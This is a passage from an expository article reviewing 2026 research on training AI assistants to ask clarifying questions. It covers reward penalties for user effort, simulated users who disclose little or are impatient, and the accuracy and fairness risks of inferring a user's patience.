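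Sun and colleagues clip each conversation's total reward to between 0 and 1 before computing advantages. Clipping at zero acts partly as a success gate. A failed conversation with three high-effort questions would total −1.5, but it scores 0, the same as a failure with one such question. The penalties therefore mostly affect the reward in conversations that at least partly succeed. The gate is only partial because a failed conversation can still receive both bonuses and score 0.1.

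Under these rewards, if the user wants no questions and the agent asks one easy question and then succeeds, it earns 1 for success and 0.05 for low effort but loses 1 for asking, which leaves 0.05. If it asks nothing and fails, it earns 0.05 for respecting the preference, or 0.1 if it also gets the effort bonus. Failing without asking therefore scores at least as well as succeeding after one question, which few users can mean when they say they want no questions.

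The published formula also subtracts the mean of the *unclipped* rewards. In a group of failures, heavy penalties pull that mean below zero, so every failure could end up with a positive advantage. The code may well differ from the formula.

The penalty sizes came from trial and error in preliminary experiments. With neither penalties nor bonuses, the agent asked 4.65 questions per session, and 51% of them were good. Penalties alone cut the number to 0.81, with 90% good. Adding the bonuses raised it to 1.10, with 93% good. The bonuses seem to correct for a tendency to ask too few questions once questions carry a risk.

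The agent also followed the eight unseen preferences better than before training. All eight concern the form of a question, such as writing it in Italian, in capital letters or with a joke. The improvement is good evidence that the agent follows instructions about style, but not that it could judge how many questions a new kind of user would tolerate.

Thirty-three programmers then tried the agent on real software issues. They scored it 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5, although GPT-5 resolved more of the issues (85% against 71%). In 79% of sessions they found the number of questions about right. But the agent asked them more high-effort questions than the other models did, and some complained about generic or excessive questioning. Evidently, questions that counted as easy in the simulator were not always easy for the programmers.

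### Users who disclose little

PPP's simulated users state their preferences and answer clearly when they can. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied users who convey less to the assistant. They replaced a share of the sentences in a cooperative simulator's replies with "[inaudible]", so the user still knew everything but the assistant received only part of each reply. They then trained assistants with forthcoming users, with users who had 40% of their sentences hidden, with a mixture, and with a schedule that gradually hid more sentences.

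The table shows the success rates of a 4-billion-parameter assistant on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench and booking tasks from ToolWOZ. In each pair, the first number is the result with forthcoming users and the second is the result with users who had 40% of their sentences removed.

| Users in training | τ²-bench | ToolWOZ |
|---|---|---|
| Forthcoming | 53.9%, 41.2% | 85.5%, 74.6% |
| 40% of sentences hidden | 47.1%, 39.2% | 85.9%, 74.8% |
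| Mixture | 51.0%, 43.1% | 86.1%, 77.8% |
| Gradually more hidden | 52.9%, 42.2% | 86.5%, 75.4% |

Every assistant served the less forthcoming users worse, and no training schedule clearly improved the service they got. The largest gain over training with forthcoming users was about three points, while three runs of the same set-up differed by six points.

A smaller penalty for questions probably wouldn't have helped much either, because the assistant couldn't identify which gap in the user's replies mattered. When Bao and colleagues told it that replies might be incomplete, it asked about five times as often after a gap, but success hardly changed. They also went back to 150 points where a reply had lost a sentence and tried different continuations. Restoring the sentence raised the average reward by 11 points. Asking the user once to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain (25% in the cases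 that survived a check of the labels), while asking after every gap recovered only 12%.

Training with hidden sentences also made forthcoming users say more. On τ²-bench, they spoke 28.7 sentences per conversation with the assistant trained at 40%, compared with 19.1 with the assistant trained on users like them.

Better credit for individual turns did help. In STAGPO, the assistant notes before each action what the task requires and what is still missing, and training compares turns from different conversations that have reached the same situation. On ToolWOZ, this raised the 4-billion-parameter assistant's success rate with the less forthcoming users from 74.8% to 81.5%. The assistant reached 80.8% even when it had trained only with forthcoming users, so the method mattered more than the choice of training users. These results come from single training runs, but a smaller model showed a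 similar pattern.

The main reservation is that real people don't mark their omissions with "[inaudible]". When someone forgets to mention a wheelchair, nothing in the text shows that something is missing, so that case is presumably harder.

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for impatient users in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They trained assistants to ask about details missing from image requests. Some simulated users answered every question, while others stopped at a point the assistant couldn't predict. When the number of questions was fixed, the assistant trained on patient users recovered 69.1% of the missing details from impatient users, compared with 65.9% for the assistant trained on impatient users. The assistant trained on patient users also did better when the assistants could decide when to stop asking.

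Both studies rewarded only the outcome and varied how much information got through, not the weight on effort, so they don't show that training can ignore differences between users. PPP rewarded the agent for treating users differently, and the agent learned to do so. Practice with difficult users may help little unless the assistant can learn from the reward or the training algorithm what to do differently for them.

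### Stated and inferred preferences

An assistant can be told a user's weight or have to guess it. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) includes a benchmark that allows for both. Its simulated user has limited patience, and a rejected proposal uses up twice as much of it as a question. The tester can show the assistant how much patience remains or hide it.

Users can see and correct their stated preferences, but they state them in advance and in general terms. A customer who has switched off questions probably still wants to be asked one if the assistant might otherwise cancel the wrong flight. It would be safer to treat this setting as a large penalty on questions than as a ban, so that the assistant can still ask when the answer is valuable enough.

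Inferring the weight from a user's behaviour saves them from filling in settings, but the behaviour can be ambiguous. Short replies might mean that someone is in a hurry, is typing on a phone or is writing in a second language. In the four-policy example, a small misjudgement usually does no harm, but a guess above 0.30 per 1,000 tokens moves the user from policy C, with 80% success, to policy A, with 50%.

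Mistaking a patient user for an impatient one can lose more reward than the reverse. Suppose a patient user's true weight is 0.1 and an impatient user's is 0.4. Giving the patient user A instead of C loses 0.20 of reward, while giving the impatient user C instead of A loses 0.10. The assistant should therefore assume impatience only if it is more than two-thirds sure. It should also be slow to settle on that view, because once it stops asking questions, it can't find out whether the user would have answered them.

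These errors can affect some groups of users more than others. If the assistant mistakes 10% of patient native speakers and 30% of patient second-language speakers for impatient users, it succeeds 77% of the time with the first group and 71% with the second. Nobody chose this gap, and it would not show in the overall average. Sun and colleagues warn that deployed agents need testing for bias against particular groups and communication styles. Bao and colleagues point out that the people who describe their needs least completely are often those with the least technical experience, who may also find it hardest to repair a failure.

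For most assistants, a single weight for everyone is probably the better default, adjusted for things the developer can observe directly, such as whether the conversation is spoken and how serious a mistake would be. Users can then raise or lower it themselves. A developer who infers users' patience could keep the inferred weight within a range that doesn't change the policy drastically, and compare success and effort between groups of users before releasing the assistant.

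Assistants may often not need to infer users' patience, because users can simply stop answering. M R and colleagues tested this with 76 people who described a picture, answered questions for as long as they liked and then received an image based on their answers. With the trained assistant, the images matched the originals better than with the untrained one, and people answered fewer questions and spent less time. When the trained assistant decided when to stop in simulation, it usually asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the missing details. It had not been trained to make that decision, since in training it always asked until the questions or the user's patience ran out.
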